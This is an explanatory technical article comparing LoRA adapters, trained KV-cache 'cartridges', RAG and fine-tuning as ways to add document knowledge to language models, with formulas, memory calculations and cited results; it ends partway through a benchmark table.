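# LoRA adapters and trained KV caches as removable knowledge modules for language models

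## What a language model knows and where knowledge can be added

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. At each step, it gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training sets the model's weights, usually several billion numbers, and whatever the model can state about the world without being given outside information comes from them. The weights stop changing after training, so a model that finished training in spring has nothing in its weights about a contract signed that summer, or about any document that its developers never had.

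LoRA adapters and cartridges are two ways to fill that gap without changing the model's original weights. Both are modules, meaning sets of trained numbers that an operator can attach to a model (the base model) and later remove. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter adds a correction to the model's weight matrices. A cartridge replaces the stored record that the model would otherwise build by processing a document.

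Our running example is a company's annual report. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the method, uses the chipmaker AMD's 2022 filing, which is almost 100,000 tokens long. An analyst might want a single figure from it, a calculation over several figures or, in the paper's own example, a poem.

### Inside the model

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers (*Stream2LLM*, 2026). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, also called the feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector on its own.

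Attention and the MLP both multiply vectors by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. Llama-type models have seven of these matrices per layer: query, key, value and output matrices for attention, and up, gate and down matrices for the MLP (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*). A model with 32 layers therefore has 224 of them, and a LoRA adapter can add a correction to any of them.

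Attention needs a formula. From each token's vector, the query, key and value matrices produce three shorter vectors, *q*, *k* and *v*. Loosely, the query encodes what the current position needs, the key what an earlier position has to offer, and the value the content that gets passed along. For the token at position *i* the output is

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t=1}^{i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}$$

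where *d* is the number of entries in a key (128 in Llama-3.1-8B). The product of *q* and *k* measures how well a query and a key match. The exponentials and the division turn the matches into positive shares that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B does this in 32 parallel units called heads. Groups of four heads share their keys and values, so the layer has only eight sets of them.

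The sum stops at *i*, so a token never draws on later tokens. The formula doesn't depend on where a key and its value came from. A pair that no text produced would therefore receive attention in the same way as any other, and cartridges depend on this.

As for where facts sit in the weights, the research that *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews points to the MLP layers. A fairly direct test comes from Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 questions that it could already answer and 8,000 that it could not. When only the attention matrices could change, the model picked up 1% of the new facts. When only the MLP matrices could change, it picked up 94%. (This concerns facts stored in weights. A cartridge supplies its content from outside, through the keys and values, so the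 result is no argument against it.)

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

When a prompt arrives, the model first processes all its tokens in parallel and computes their keys and values at every layer. This phase, called prefill, accounts for most of the pause before an answer begins. In the next phase, decoding, the model generates one token at a time and computes each new token's keys and values. A token's keys and values never change once computed, and every later token needs them (Lockwood, 2026, *What are KV caches really?*). Serving software therefore stores them in a KV cache. Without one, the model would have to repeat the prefill for every token of the answer.

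The cache grows in strict proportion to the text, because each token adds one key and one value for every key-value head in every layer. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, writes its size as

$$\text{bytes}=2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times d\times\text{tokens}\times\text{bytes per number}$$

with the 2 standing for keys and values. For Llama-3-8B, at two bytes per number, this comes to 131,072 bytes per token, or about 13 GB for the annual report. The model's own weights take about 16 GB. Meanwhile the plain text of a 70,000-word document fills only 400 kilobytes, according to Stanford HAI's *Offline “Studying” Shrinks the Cost of Contextually Aware AI* (2025), so a cache for a text of roughly that length is some 30,000 times larger than the text.

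Newer attention designs reduce the KV cache memory needed per token. Singh reports 0.82 MB for Llama-2-13B and 0.07 MB for DeepSeek-V2. With all of these designs, the cache still grows linearly with the number of tokens.

The cache's size also limits speed. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) explains that prefill is mostly arithmetic, while decoding does little arithmetic per step but has to fetch the stored keys and values from memory again for each new token. Users with different documents also need separate caches. A processor with 80 GB of memory that already holds the 8B model has room for the caches of four annual reports, but not quite five.

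### Four ways to supply new knowledge

The obvious method is to paste the report into the prompt. This is usually called in-context learning, a term that used to be narrower. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, use it for giving GPT-3 an instruction and a few worked examples, but it now covers answering from any text in the prompt. The method works well. Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, tested Qwen3-8B on five sets of questions about documents that were mostly not in its training data. The model averaged 24.9 out of 100 with no document and 73.6 with the right document in the prompt.

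Long documents are expensive to process and use a lot of memory because they require a long prefill and a large cache. Operators can partly offset this with prefix caching, which lets requests that begin with the same text share one stored cache. *Tutti* (2026) reports that this reduces the cost per token by up to about 90%. But the stored cache is as large as before, and the model must still attend to all of it for each answer.

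Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) keeps the prompt short. In its standard form, software splits the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector. For each question, it adds to the prompt only the few chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to adapt a model to outside knowledge. RAG needs no access to the model's weights, and its operator can update the documents at any time.

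The model gets fragments of documents, so it may see a row of figures from a financial report without the heading that gives their unit. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) measured this on the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, where the unit is sometimes the lakh (100,000) and sometimes the crore (10 million). With plain chunks of 2,000 characters, 18% of the chunks containing figures had no unit. A splitter that copied the headings into the chunks reduced this to 0.3%, but about 29% of the chunks still lacked a fiscal year.

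On 51 questions about these accounts, ordinary vector search led to 15.7% correct answers, or 35.3% after tuning. A model that could search the whole text and choose which lines to read got 58.8%. Keyword search did about as well as that model, as far as one can tell from 51 questions. The headings missing from the chunks are therefore probably only part of the reason vector search did poorly, and matching by vectors is the other part.

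Similar problems occur with American company filings. In *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, Kobeissi and Langlais (2026) gave the search software the correct filing for each of 150 questions. The top five chunks still covered only 60% of the pages that held the evidence. Restricting the search to the correct pages raised the share of correct numerical answers from 26% to just 34%, so their 7-billion-parameter model had difficulties beyond retrieval. Tang and colleagues describe a shift towards agents, which are models that decide what to look up and how often. This should help with fragments, since an agent that finds a figure without its heading can search again for the heading.

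Full fine-tuning adds knowledge to the weights by continuing to train all of them. The training text can be the raw document or, in supervised fine-tuning, questions with answers. The model loses some of its earlier knowledge in the process, and every customer with private documents needs a separate copy of the model (16 GB each, for an 8B model).

Catastrophic forgetting is a loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data. Kaplan and colleagues measured it with a separate set of questions that the model could answer before training and that were left out of the training data. Accuracy on these questions first reached 93% as the model got used to the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed level in a run with no new facts.

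New facts also seem to do harm mainly where they resemble old ones. Teaching the model that an invented city called Bergadena lies in Greece produced errors about real cities such as Milan. When the new facts were about random identifiers instead of city-like names, there was almost no forgetting, even with a million of them. This pattern would be a problem for a company adding a new annual report that closely resembles its last one.

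*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows that mixing the original training data back in greatly reduces forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier output probabilities. Full fine-tuning still requires separate copies of the model, however, and it may also be less accurate. In the Amazon comparison by Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues, it averaged 59.8, against 64.5 for LoRA adapters and 70.6 for cartridges, with the correct document's module always loaded. Full fine-tuning did worst on the tests that penalise badly formed answers, and the researchers connect this with forgetting.

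The remaining option is to attach a module. The base model's weights stay frozen, so one copy of them serves every customer, and removing the module restores the original model exactly, including anything the module made it forget. The model may still lose knowledge while the module is attached. When Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA and several other constraints on the weights, accuracy on the untouched facts ended between 78% and 84%, compared with 78% for full fine-tuning.

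Modules of this kind began as a way to adapt a model to a task while training far fewer parameters than fine-tuning does. In 2019, Neil Houlsby and colleagues inserted small trainable layers into a frozen model. These layers are called bottleneck adapters because they project each vector down to a smaller dimension and back up. In 2021, Li and Liang introduced prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors before the input. The model attends to these "virtual tokens" as if they were text. Li and Liang report that bottleneck adapters add 2–4% to a model's parameters, while prefix-tuning adds 0.1%. Edward Hu and colleagues published LoRA the same year.

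Li and Liang tested their prefixes on turning tables into sentences and summarising news. Other groups later used LoRA to store texts. The 2025 cartridges are a simplified form of prefix-tuning in which the prefix has to hold a whole document.

### Facts, skills and styles

That change of purpose affects how to read the evidence, because a method that teaches a task well may store a document poorly. AMD's revenue in 2022 is a fact. Working out a growth rate from two years' revenue is a skill, and replying in one line with the unit attached is a style. Training often teaches all three at once. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that supervised fine-tuning can mix learning new knowledge with learning a task's pattern, so a better score does not show which one improved.

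Training can improve a model's skill by adding very little information. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, to train 13 numbers attached to a 7-billion-parameter model. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%, whereas supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. (Another table in the paper, based on a different test set-up, lists the untrained model at 88%, so part of the gain may come from answer format.) The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, which is too little to store arithmetic, let alone the contents of an annual report, so they must be bringing out an ability the model already had.

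The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from its initial training, and that later training mostly selects a format for its answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that critics dispute the hypothesis, partly because its terms are vague. The attention-only run by Kaplan and colleagues fits it well, at least for question-answering. The model got 95% of the familiar questions right in the new format while learning almost no new facts.

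New facts are the hardest knowledge to add because the model has no latent copy to draw on. Even after learning a fact, a model may fail to retrieve it when the prompt takes a different form. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model the capitals of invented countries using sentences like "The capital of X is Y". The model completed such sentences correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never gave the right capital when prompted with the list entry "- Capital of X:", even after training four times as long.

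Earlier practice on other countries in five different wordings did help, raising the list entry to 97.7%. Practice with the wrong capitals still raised it to 63.9%, so a good part of the gain came from learning a way of answering rather than any fact. These were small models without the varied training that commercial models get, and the gap may well be narrower in other models. But Jang and colleagues found the same separation when they trained with LoRA, and Eyuboglu and colleagues found something similar with cartridges. A cartridge trained on a document's raw text could reproduce the text perfectly but did badly on most other questions about it.

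## How a LoRA adapter changes a model's output

A LoRA adapter corrects a weight matrix by running a second, much smaller calculation beside it. Take a weight matrix *W* that turns a vector of $d_{in}$ numbers into a vector of $d_{out}$ numbers. With the adapter attached, the model computes as if the matrix were

$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

where *A* has *r* rows and $d_{in}$ columns, *B* has $d_{out}$ rows and *r* columns, and γ is a fixed number. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so the addition works entry by entry. The inner dimension *r* is the adapter's rank. Most work uses ranks between 8 and 64, while the matrices of an 8B model have thousands of rows and columns.

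For an input vector *x*, the same formula reads

$$W'x=Wx+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{r}(a_i\cdot x)\,b_i$$

where $a_i$ is a row of *A* and $b_i$ the matching column of *B*. The more the input points in the direction of $a_i$, the more of $b_i$ the adapter adds to the output. Suppose a rank-1 adapter has *a* = (1, 0, −1), *b* = (0, 0.5) and γ = 2. For the input (3, 5, 1), the product of *a* and the input is 2, so the adapter adds 2 × 2 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 2) to whatever *W* produces. For the input (4, 5, 4) the product is 0, and the adapter adds nothing. With 16 rows and real inputs, a sum of exactly zero almost never happens, which is one reason an adapter can disturb answers to unrelated questions.

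A rank-16 adapter can change a matrix's output only along 16 directions, in any combination. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) justified this restriction in *LoRA* by hypothesizing that fitting a trained model to a new task takes only a low-rank change to its weights. They did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task, and gave as a counterexample a task in a language the model had never seen in training.

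### One vector's path through the model

For example, if an analyst asks Llama-3.1-8B about AMD's revenue, a layer in the middle of the model receives a vector of 4,096 numbers for the token "revenue". The frozen query matrix multiplies this vector to produce 4,096 new numbers, which takes about 16.8 million multiplications. The adapter's matrix *A* reduces the same vector to 16 numbers and its matrix *B* expands these to 4,096, which takes 131,072 multiplications in total. The model scales the adapter's result by γ and adds it to the frozen matrix's result.

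The same thing happens at every other matrix that has an adapter. Each layer passes slightly altered vectors to the next, and the last layer's vector determines the probability of each possible next token. If training has gone well, the right digits become much more probable after "AMD's revenue in 2022 was".

The altered vectors also produce different keys and values in the layers above, so a KV cache computed without the adapter differs from one computed with it. An operator who switches adapters during a conversation should therefore run the prefill again.

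### Training the two matrices

Training changes only *A* and *B*. At the start, *A* holds small random numbers and *B* holds zeros, so *BA* is zero and the model's output is identical to the base model's. If both matrices started at zero, training could never change them, because each matrix's gradient, which gives the direction of its updates, has the other matrix as a factor.

The zero start also makes training slow at first. John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explain in *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) that changes to *A* hardly matter while *B* is small, so the effective learning rate rises as *B* grows.

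The factor γ is normally α/*r*, where the operator chooses the constant α. Dividing by the rank keeps early updates about equally large at every rank, so one learning rate (the size of each training step) suits them all. With α = 32, Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) recommends α = 2*r*. In its experiments at rank 256, α = 512 gave much better results than 32 or 256, whatever the learning rate. Both rules give γ = 2 at rank 16, but at rank 256 their values differ by a factor of 16. Thinking Machines Lab could not improve on its own setting, so the choice at high ranks remains open.

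Freezing *W* saves memory, because the usual training software keeps several extra numbers for each weight it trains. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Freezing *W* also saves arithmetic. For a square matrix with *N* rows, full fine-tuning takes 3*N*² multiplications per token: *N*² to compute the output, *N*² to pass the gradient back to the layer below and *N*² for the gradient of the weights. LoRA replaces the last *N*² with a much smaller 6*Nr*, so it needs little more than two thirds as many multiplications. But in the standard software that Biderman and colleagues timed, LoRA tended to be slower than full fine-tuning at the same batch size (the number of examples per training step).

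### How large an adapter is

An adapter on one matrix has *r* × ($d_{in}$ + $d_{out}$) parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives the following counts per layer for each unit of rank:

| Matrix | Input size | Output size | Parameters per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
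| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| All seven | | | 81,920 |

The key and value matrices have only 1,024 outputs each (eight sets of 128 numbers). At rank 16, the whole adapter has 81,920 × 16 × 32 layers = 41,943,040 parameters, about half a percent of the model, and takes 83.9 MB at two bytes per parameter. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports 17.4 million parameters and 35 MB for a rank-16 adapter on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and the rule gives the same parameter count.

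This size depends on the rank and the base model, not on the document, so a two-page memo and a 100,000-token annual report would both get 84 MB adapters. An 84 MB KV cache would cover only 640 tokens of the report.

### Attaching, detaching and switching

Software attaches an adapter by loading *A* and *B* and adding the second path to the calculation, and detaches it by dropping that path. Hugging Face's open-source library saves an adapter as a settings file and a weights file. The weights file is 6.3 MB for a model with 350 million parameters. A model can hold several adapters under different names, and Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes a command that activates one and disables the others. Another function overwrites a loaded adapter's weights with those of a new one, which should be faster than deleting the old adapter first, according to Hugging Face's *Hotswapping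 adapters*.

An operator can also add γ*BA* to *W* before the model answers, which removes the second path and its small delay, and subtract it later. Hu and colleagues note that merging the weights this way makes it awkward to process requests for different adapters together, since each adapter needs its own version of *W*. With separate paths, serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang keep many adapters in memory and handle such requests in one batch. Hu and colleagues also calculate that storing a hundred versions of GPT-3 would take 35 TB as full copies, but 354 GB as one base model with a hundred 35 MB adapters.

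### Why an adapter fits only one base model

An adapter often will not load on another model because the models' shapes differ. For example, Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while Qwen3.5-2B has 24 and replaces three out of four attention layers with a type that lacks the same query, key and value matrices. Much of an adapter trained on the older model therefore has no matching matrices to modify in the newer one.

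An adapter can also work poorly on a different model whose matrices have the right shapes. Training fits *A* to the vectors that one network feeds into each matrix, and *B* to what the rest of that network does with the result. Chen and colleagues tested this with adapters that predict which of 15 tags a user would give a film. They copied the adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later release with the same architecture but further training. The adapters loaded without trouble, but accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and the later model with the adapters got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. Exact figures from a document might survive a change of base model less well than preferences do, but the experiment tested only preferences.

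*Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes converting adapters between models by matching the main directions of their weight matrices, which requires no training data. Chen and colleagues found that their implementation of a different published conversion performed poorly between two Phi models. Their own method uses the old model with its adapter as a teacher and trains a new adapter to reproduce its predictions. On film tagging, this came within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's original choices, which a phone may no longer have. A company that trained an adapter on its annual report still has the report and can train a new adapter on it, but it must do this for every document each time the base model changes.

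### Which matrices to adapt

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the MLP for future work. With a budget of 18 million parameters on GPT-3, adapting the query and value matrices together worked best overall. Many later projects copied this setup, which is poorly suited to storing facts.

Biderman and colleagues compared adapters on attention, on the MLP and on both, using Llama-2-7B and a set of programming exercises. Attention alone did worst, and most of the gain from adapting both came from the MLP. A higher parameter count doesn't explain this, because in a test by Thinking Machines Lab on Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, although each had about 250 million parameters. Adapting attention as well as the MLP brought no further improvement.

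*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found the same with strings of random tokens, which knowledge of language cannot help predict. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an MLP adapter stored more than four times as much as an attention adapter of nearly equal size. The researchers point out that an MLP adapter changes the vector at the current position directly, while an attention adapter works only through the attention shares and through averages over earlier positions. They also found attention adapters sensitive to the learning rate, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The gap is consistent with the attention-only run by Kaplan and colleagues, which taught the model almost no new facts.

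There is at least one exception, which concerns behaviour. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) trained adapters on records of models working through long tasks. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the attention-only adapter did better, mainly because the model delivered a finished plan more often (78% of cases against 67%). On a 9-billion-parameter model, the adapter that included the MLP did better. For a document, adapting all seven matrices is the safe choice.

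### Does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning on GPT-3. At turning questions into database queries, LoRA scored 73.4% or 74.0%, depending on the adapter's size, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. It was also slightly ahead at judging whether one sentence follows from another. But these tasks were fairly easy for so large a model, and an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was already enough for them. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites another early comparison, over more than 100 tasks, in which LoRA averaged about two points less than full fine-tuning.

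Biderman and colleagues chose harder material in 2024. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, in each case once with up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and once with questions and answers. They adapted all seven matrices at ranks 16, 64 and 256 and searched for the best learning rate for each method. HumanEval, the programming test, consists of 164 short coding problems, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems. The best scores were:

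| Training material | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | HumanEval | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematics, raw text | GSM8K | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code, questions and answers | HumanEval | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | GSM8K | 64.2% | 63.4% |

When trained on raw text, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with more data. On questions and answers, rank 256 caught up, but lower ranks did not always. After four passes through the code questions, rank 16 reached 35.8% and rank 64 reached 41.7%. The weight changes from full fine-tuning on raw code had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical adapters. This suggests that full fine-tuning doesn't usually find a good low-rank solution, though the paper acknowledges that one could still exist.

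*LoRA Without Regret* reached a more favourable conclusion the following year. Its experiments covered ranks 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with the learning rate tuned separately for each condition. They measured how well the model predicted the training text instead of scoring its answers. On datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, high-rank LoRA improved as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

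On this account, LoRA matches full fine-tuning if the adapter covers all layers, especially the MLP layers, and has enough parameters to hold the information being learned. It also needs a learning rate about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both makes LoRA look worse than it is. Even under good conditions, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some runs, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods worked best with small batches, however.

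Learning rates have also made it hard to compare LoRA with its many variants. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), the variants reached about the same peak performance as ordinary LoRA once each was trained at a suitable rate. The best rate for one variant was less than a tenth of LoRA's.

The two works' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Biderman and colleagues also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning when they trained on a broad mix of instructions, and adapter capacity explains much of the remaining difference. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that ordinary training text contains roughly one bit of information per token, and models are estimated to store around two bits per parameter. On those figures, 20 billion tokens contain about 20 billion bits, while a rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B can store only 1.3 billion, far too few to hold the raw text. But capacity does not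 explain everything, since a rank-64 adapter had room for about four times the information in the 73 million tokens of code questions and still fell short of full fine-tuning.

The evidence that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning is weaker than it first appeared. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the model averaged 54.5% with full fine-tuning and 61.7% with LoRA. After training on mathematics, there was almost no difference. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the methods over a range of learning rates rather than at the single best one. For every LoRA result, they found a full fine-tuning result that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, often just by using a lower rate. Their test on a 7-billion-parameter model used the same mathematics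 questions on which Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting, so LoRA's advantage on code may still hold at that size.

### Facts need more room than rewards

Capacity matters much less when the training signal is a reward. In Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning tests, each complete answer received a single score, which provides about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 2.6 million parameters, matched full fine-tuning. The small amount of information in the reward also helps explain the 13-parameter result of Morris and colleagues.

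Facts are different because their content has to come from the training text. Tan and colleagues showed this by planting random two-digit codes among the training examples for a rank-4 adapter. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the codes, while reinforcement learning with the same adapter stored none. Even for codes that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model guessed correctly in at most 10 of 1,536 attempts, so there was almost nothing to reward. Both methods did equally well at three-digit addition, which the model could mostly do already. An operator who wants AMD's revenue in an adapter should train on text that contains the figure.

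In the same experiment, repetition increased how much the adapter stored. The adapter stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number when the number appeared once in the training set, and 23.8 bits when it appeared 16 times. Training went through the set three times.

In practice, training stores far less in an adapter than the capacity estimate allows. By that estimate, even a rank-1 adapter has ample room for a 100,000-token annual report, which might hold a few hundred thousand bits. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of ranks 2 to 1,024 on invented telephone numbers and on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy", in sets of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Accuracy dropped as the sets grew, earliest at low ranks. With 8,000 to 14,000 tokens of false statements, raising the rank still steadily improved accuracy, although by the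 estimate even the smallest adapters had room to spare.

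## How a trained KV cache stands in for a document

A cartridge replaces only the KV cache that a document would have produced and, unlike a LoRA adapter, leaves the model's calculations unchanged. Eyuboglu and colleagues chose the name because swapping these caches reminded them of changing game cartridges in an old console.

### From prefix-tuning to cartridges

Cartridges build on Li and Liang's prefix-tuning, which trains vectors at every layer. Training can set the keys and values in layer 20 independently of those in layer 19, so it can produce caches that no text prompt could.

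A cartridge consists of *p* keys and *p* values for each key-value head in every layer. In each training step, the software compares the model's next-token probabilities with a target, passes the gradient back through the frozen layers and adjusts only the numbers in the cartridge. (The targets come from self-study, in which the model converses with itself about the document.)

To answer a question, the software loads the cartridge as if the model had just finished the prefill for a prompt of *p* tokens. The question's tokens then start at position *p* + 1. Serving programs already store separate prefixes for many users, so they can handle cartridges with few changes. But the cartridge has to come first. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) point out in *Cartridges at Scale* that if a user brings up a new document mid-conversation, putting its cartridge at the front invalidates all the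 keys and values computed so far. The model must then process the conversation again.

### Attention with a prefix is a mixture

The attention formula shows what the added entries do to an answer. Write $\hat k_m$ and $\hat v_m$ for the cartridge's keys and values, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ for those of the ordinary tokens, meaning the question and the answer so far. For a query *q*, add up the exponentials of each group separately:

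$$P(q)=\sum_{m=1}^{p}\exp(q\cdot \hat k_m/\sqrt{d}),\qquad T(q)=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})$$

Attention divides by the sum of all exponentials, so the output is

$$y=\frac{\sum_{m}\exp(q\cdot \hat k_m/\sqrt{d})\,\hat v_m+\sum_{j}\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})\,v_j}{P(q)+T(q)}$$

If the cartridge's part of the numerator is divided by *P*(*q*) alone, the result is what attention would return if only the cartridge existed. Call this $y_{\text{prefix}}$. Dividing the ordinary tokens' part by *T*(*q*) gives $y_{\text{tokens}}$, the output without any cartridge. Therefore

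$$y=(1-\lambda(q))\,y_{\text{tokens}}+\lambda(q)\,y_{\text{prefix}},\qquad \lambda(q)=\frac{P(q)}{P(q)+T(q)}$$

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives this form. The form is exact and holds for each head separately.

Suppose a cartridge has two entries, and a question about AMD's revenue produces exponentials of 6 and 2 for them, while the exponentials for the ordinary tokens add up to 2. Then λ is 8/10, so four fifths of the head's output comes from the cartridge. If someone asks for a poem about the sea, the cartridge's exponentials might be 0.3 and 0.2 and those for the ordinary tokens might total 4.5, which lowers λ to 0.1. The keys thus determine how much weight the cartridge gets for each query, and the values determine what it contributes to the output.

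Exponentials are always positive, so λ never reaches zero. A loaded cartridge therefore takes some attention away from the user's own words whatever the question is, which is one way it can cause interference. LoRA, by contrast, adds its correction to the frozen matrix's result without reducing that result.

The formula also implies that, for a given query, the cartridge scales down the attention to all ordinary tokens by the same factor, so it can't change their relative shares. If "revenue" gets twice as much attention as "2022" without the cartridge, it still gets twice as much with it. This is strictly true only in the first layer. In later layers, as Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) note in *ReasonCACHE*, the cartridge has already changed the vectors used to compute the queries, keys and values.

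### What a short cache has to reproduce

The same formula applies to a full document in the prompt, with the document's keys and values in place of the cartridge's. A short cache would be a perfect substitute if, for every query, it returned the same average as the document's cache and had the same sum *P*(*q*). Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, call this sum the attention mass. A cache with the right average but too little mass will get too little weight relative to the tokens that follow it. This happens when software shortens a cache simply by deleting entries.

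No short cache can match the document's mass for every query. If the query is all zeros, every exponential equals 1, so 100,000 document tokens have a mass of 100,000 and 2,048 cartridge entries have a mass of 2,048. Zweiger and colleagues add a number to each remaining key's match score so that one key can have the mass of many. Cartridges have no such numbers, but their keys can compensate by producing higher match scores on the queries that matter. Raising a score by 3.9 multiplies an entry's mass by 49, about the ratio of 100,000 to 2,048.

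Cartridge training compares only the model's final next-token probabilities, not the average or the mass in each head, so these may well differ from the original cache's even when the model gives the right answer.

### How large a cartridge is

Each cartridge entry takes the same amount of memory as a cached token, which is 128 KiB for Llama-3.1-8B. A cartridge with 2,048 entries therefore takes 256 MiB and contains 134 million numbers, as many as a rank-51 LoRA adapter. The annual report's full cache is 49 times as large. The 80 GB processor that had room for four such caches alongside the model could hold more than 200 of these cartridges.

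The cache's size depends on the base model and on *p*, which the operator chooses, but not on the document. The same 256 MiB would give a compression ratio of 49 for the annual report and about 5 for a 10,000-token contract. Hardalov and colleagues report about 141 MiB per 1,000 entries for Qwen3-8B and 250 MiB for Qwen3-32B. Training the cache takes about four times as much memory as storing it.

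### Where training starts

Starting values matter far more for a cartridge than for a LoRA adapter. Li and Liang found that training a prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate. They avoided this by training a smaller matrix and a network that expanded it into the prefix, then discarding the network.

Eyuboglu and colleagues dropped the extra network. They run the model on the first *p* tokens of the document, take the resulting KV cache and train that. On LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about patient records, they compared three starting points:

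| Starting values | Accuracy on LongHealth |
|---|---|
| Random vectors | 29.9% |
| Cache of an unrelated text (Wikipedia's article on gradients) | 51.3% |
| Cache of the document's first *p* tokens | 55.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from starting with a cache that the model itself produced, whatever the text was about. Using the right document adds only 4 points, though it might add more for a document whose opening pages are more useful.

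Hardalov and colleagues trained a separate cartridge for each document in a collection and saw a clearer benefit from starting each cartridge from its own document. Compared with starting from an arbitrary text, this roughly halved the initial training loss and lowered the final loss by about 10%. Averaging the document's cache down to the required length did no better than cutting it off after *p* tokens.

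The first 2,048 tokens of an annual report cover only its first few pages, so Diaz (2025), in *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, initialized the cache with 64-token pieces taken at random from the whole document. In ten training runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about AMD's report, this reached a set level of quality in fewer steps than initializing with the opening tokens. The test covered only one document and measured training speed, so it doesn't show that the finished caches were better.

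Eyuboglu and colleagues now freeze the first entry of the cache and train the rest. The first entry holds the key and value of the token that marks the beginning of the text, which are the same in every prompt. A head's attention shares have to add up to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant, and models tend to put the surplus on this token, called the attention sink. When they let training change its key and value, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%, dropped below 30% in some runs before recovering.

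### How well cartridges replace the full text

Eyuboglu and colleagues released their results in June 2025 and published them at the ICLR conference in 2026. Averaged over their benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of the full text in the prompt with 38.6 times less memory and allowed 26.4 times the peak throughput (tokens generated per second for all users together). The three main benchmarks are quite different:

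| Benchmark | Text | Model | What the score measures |
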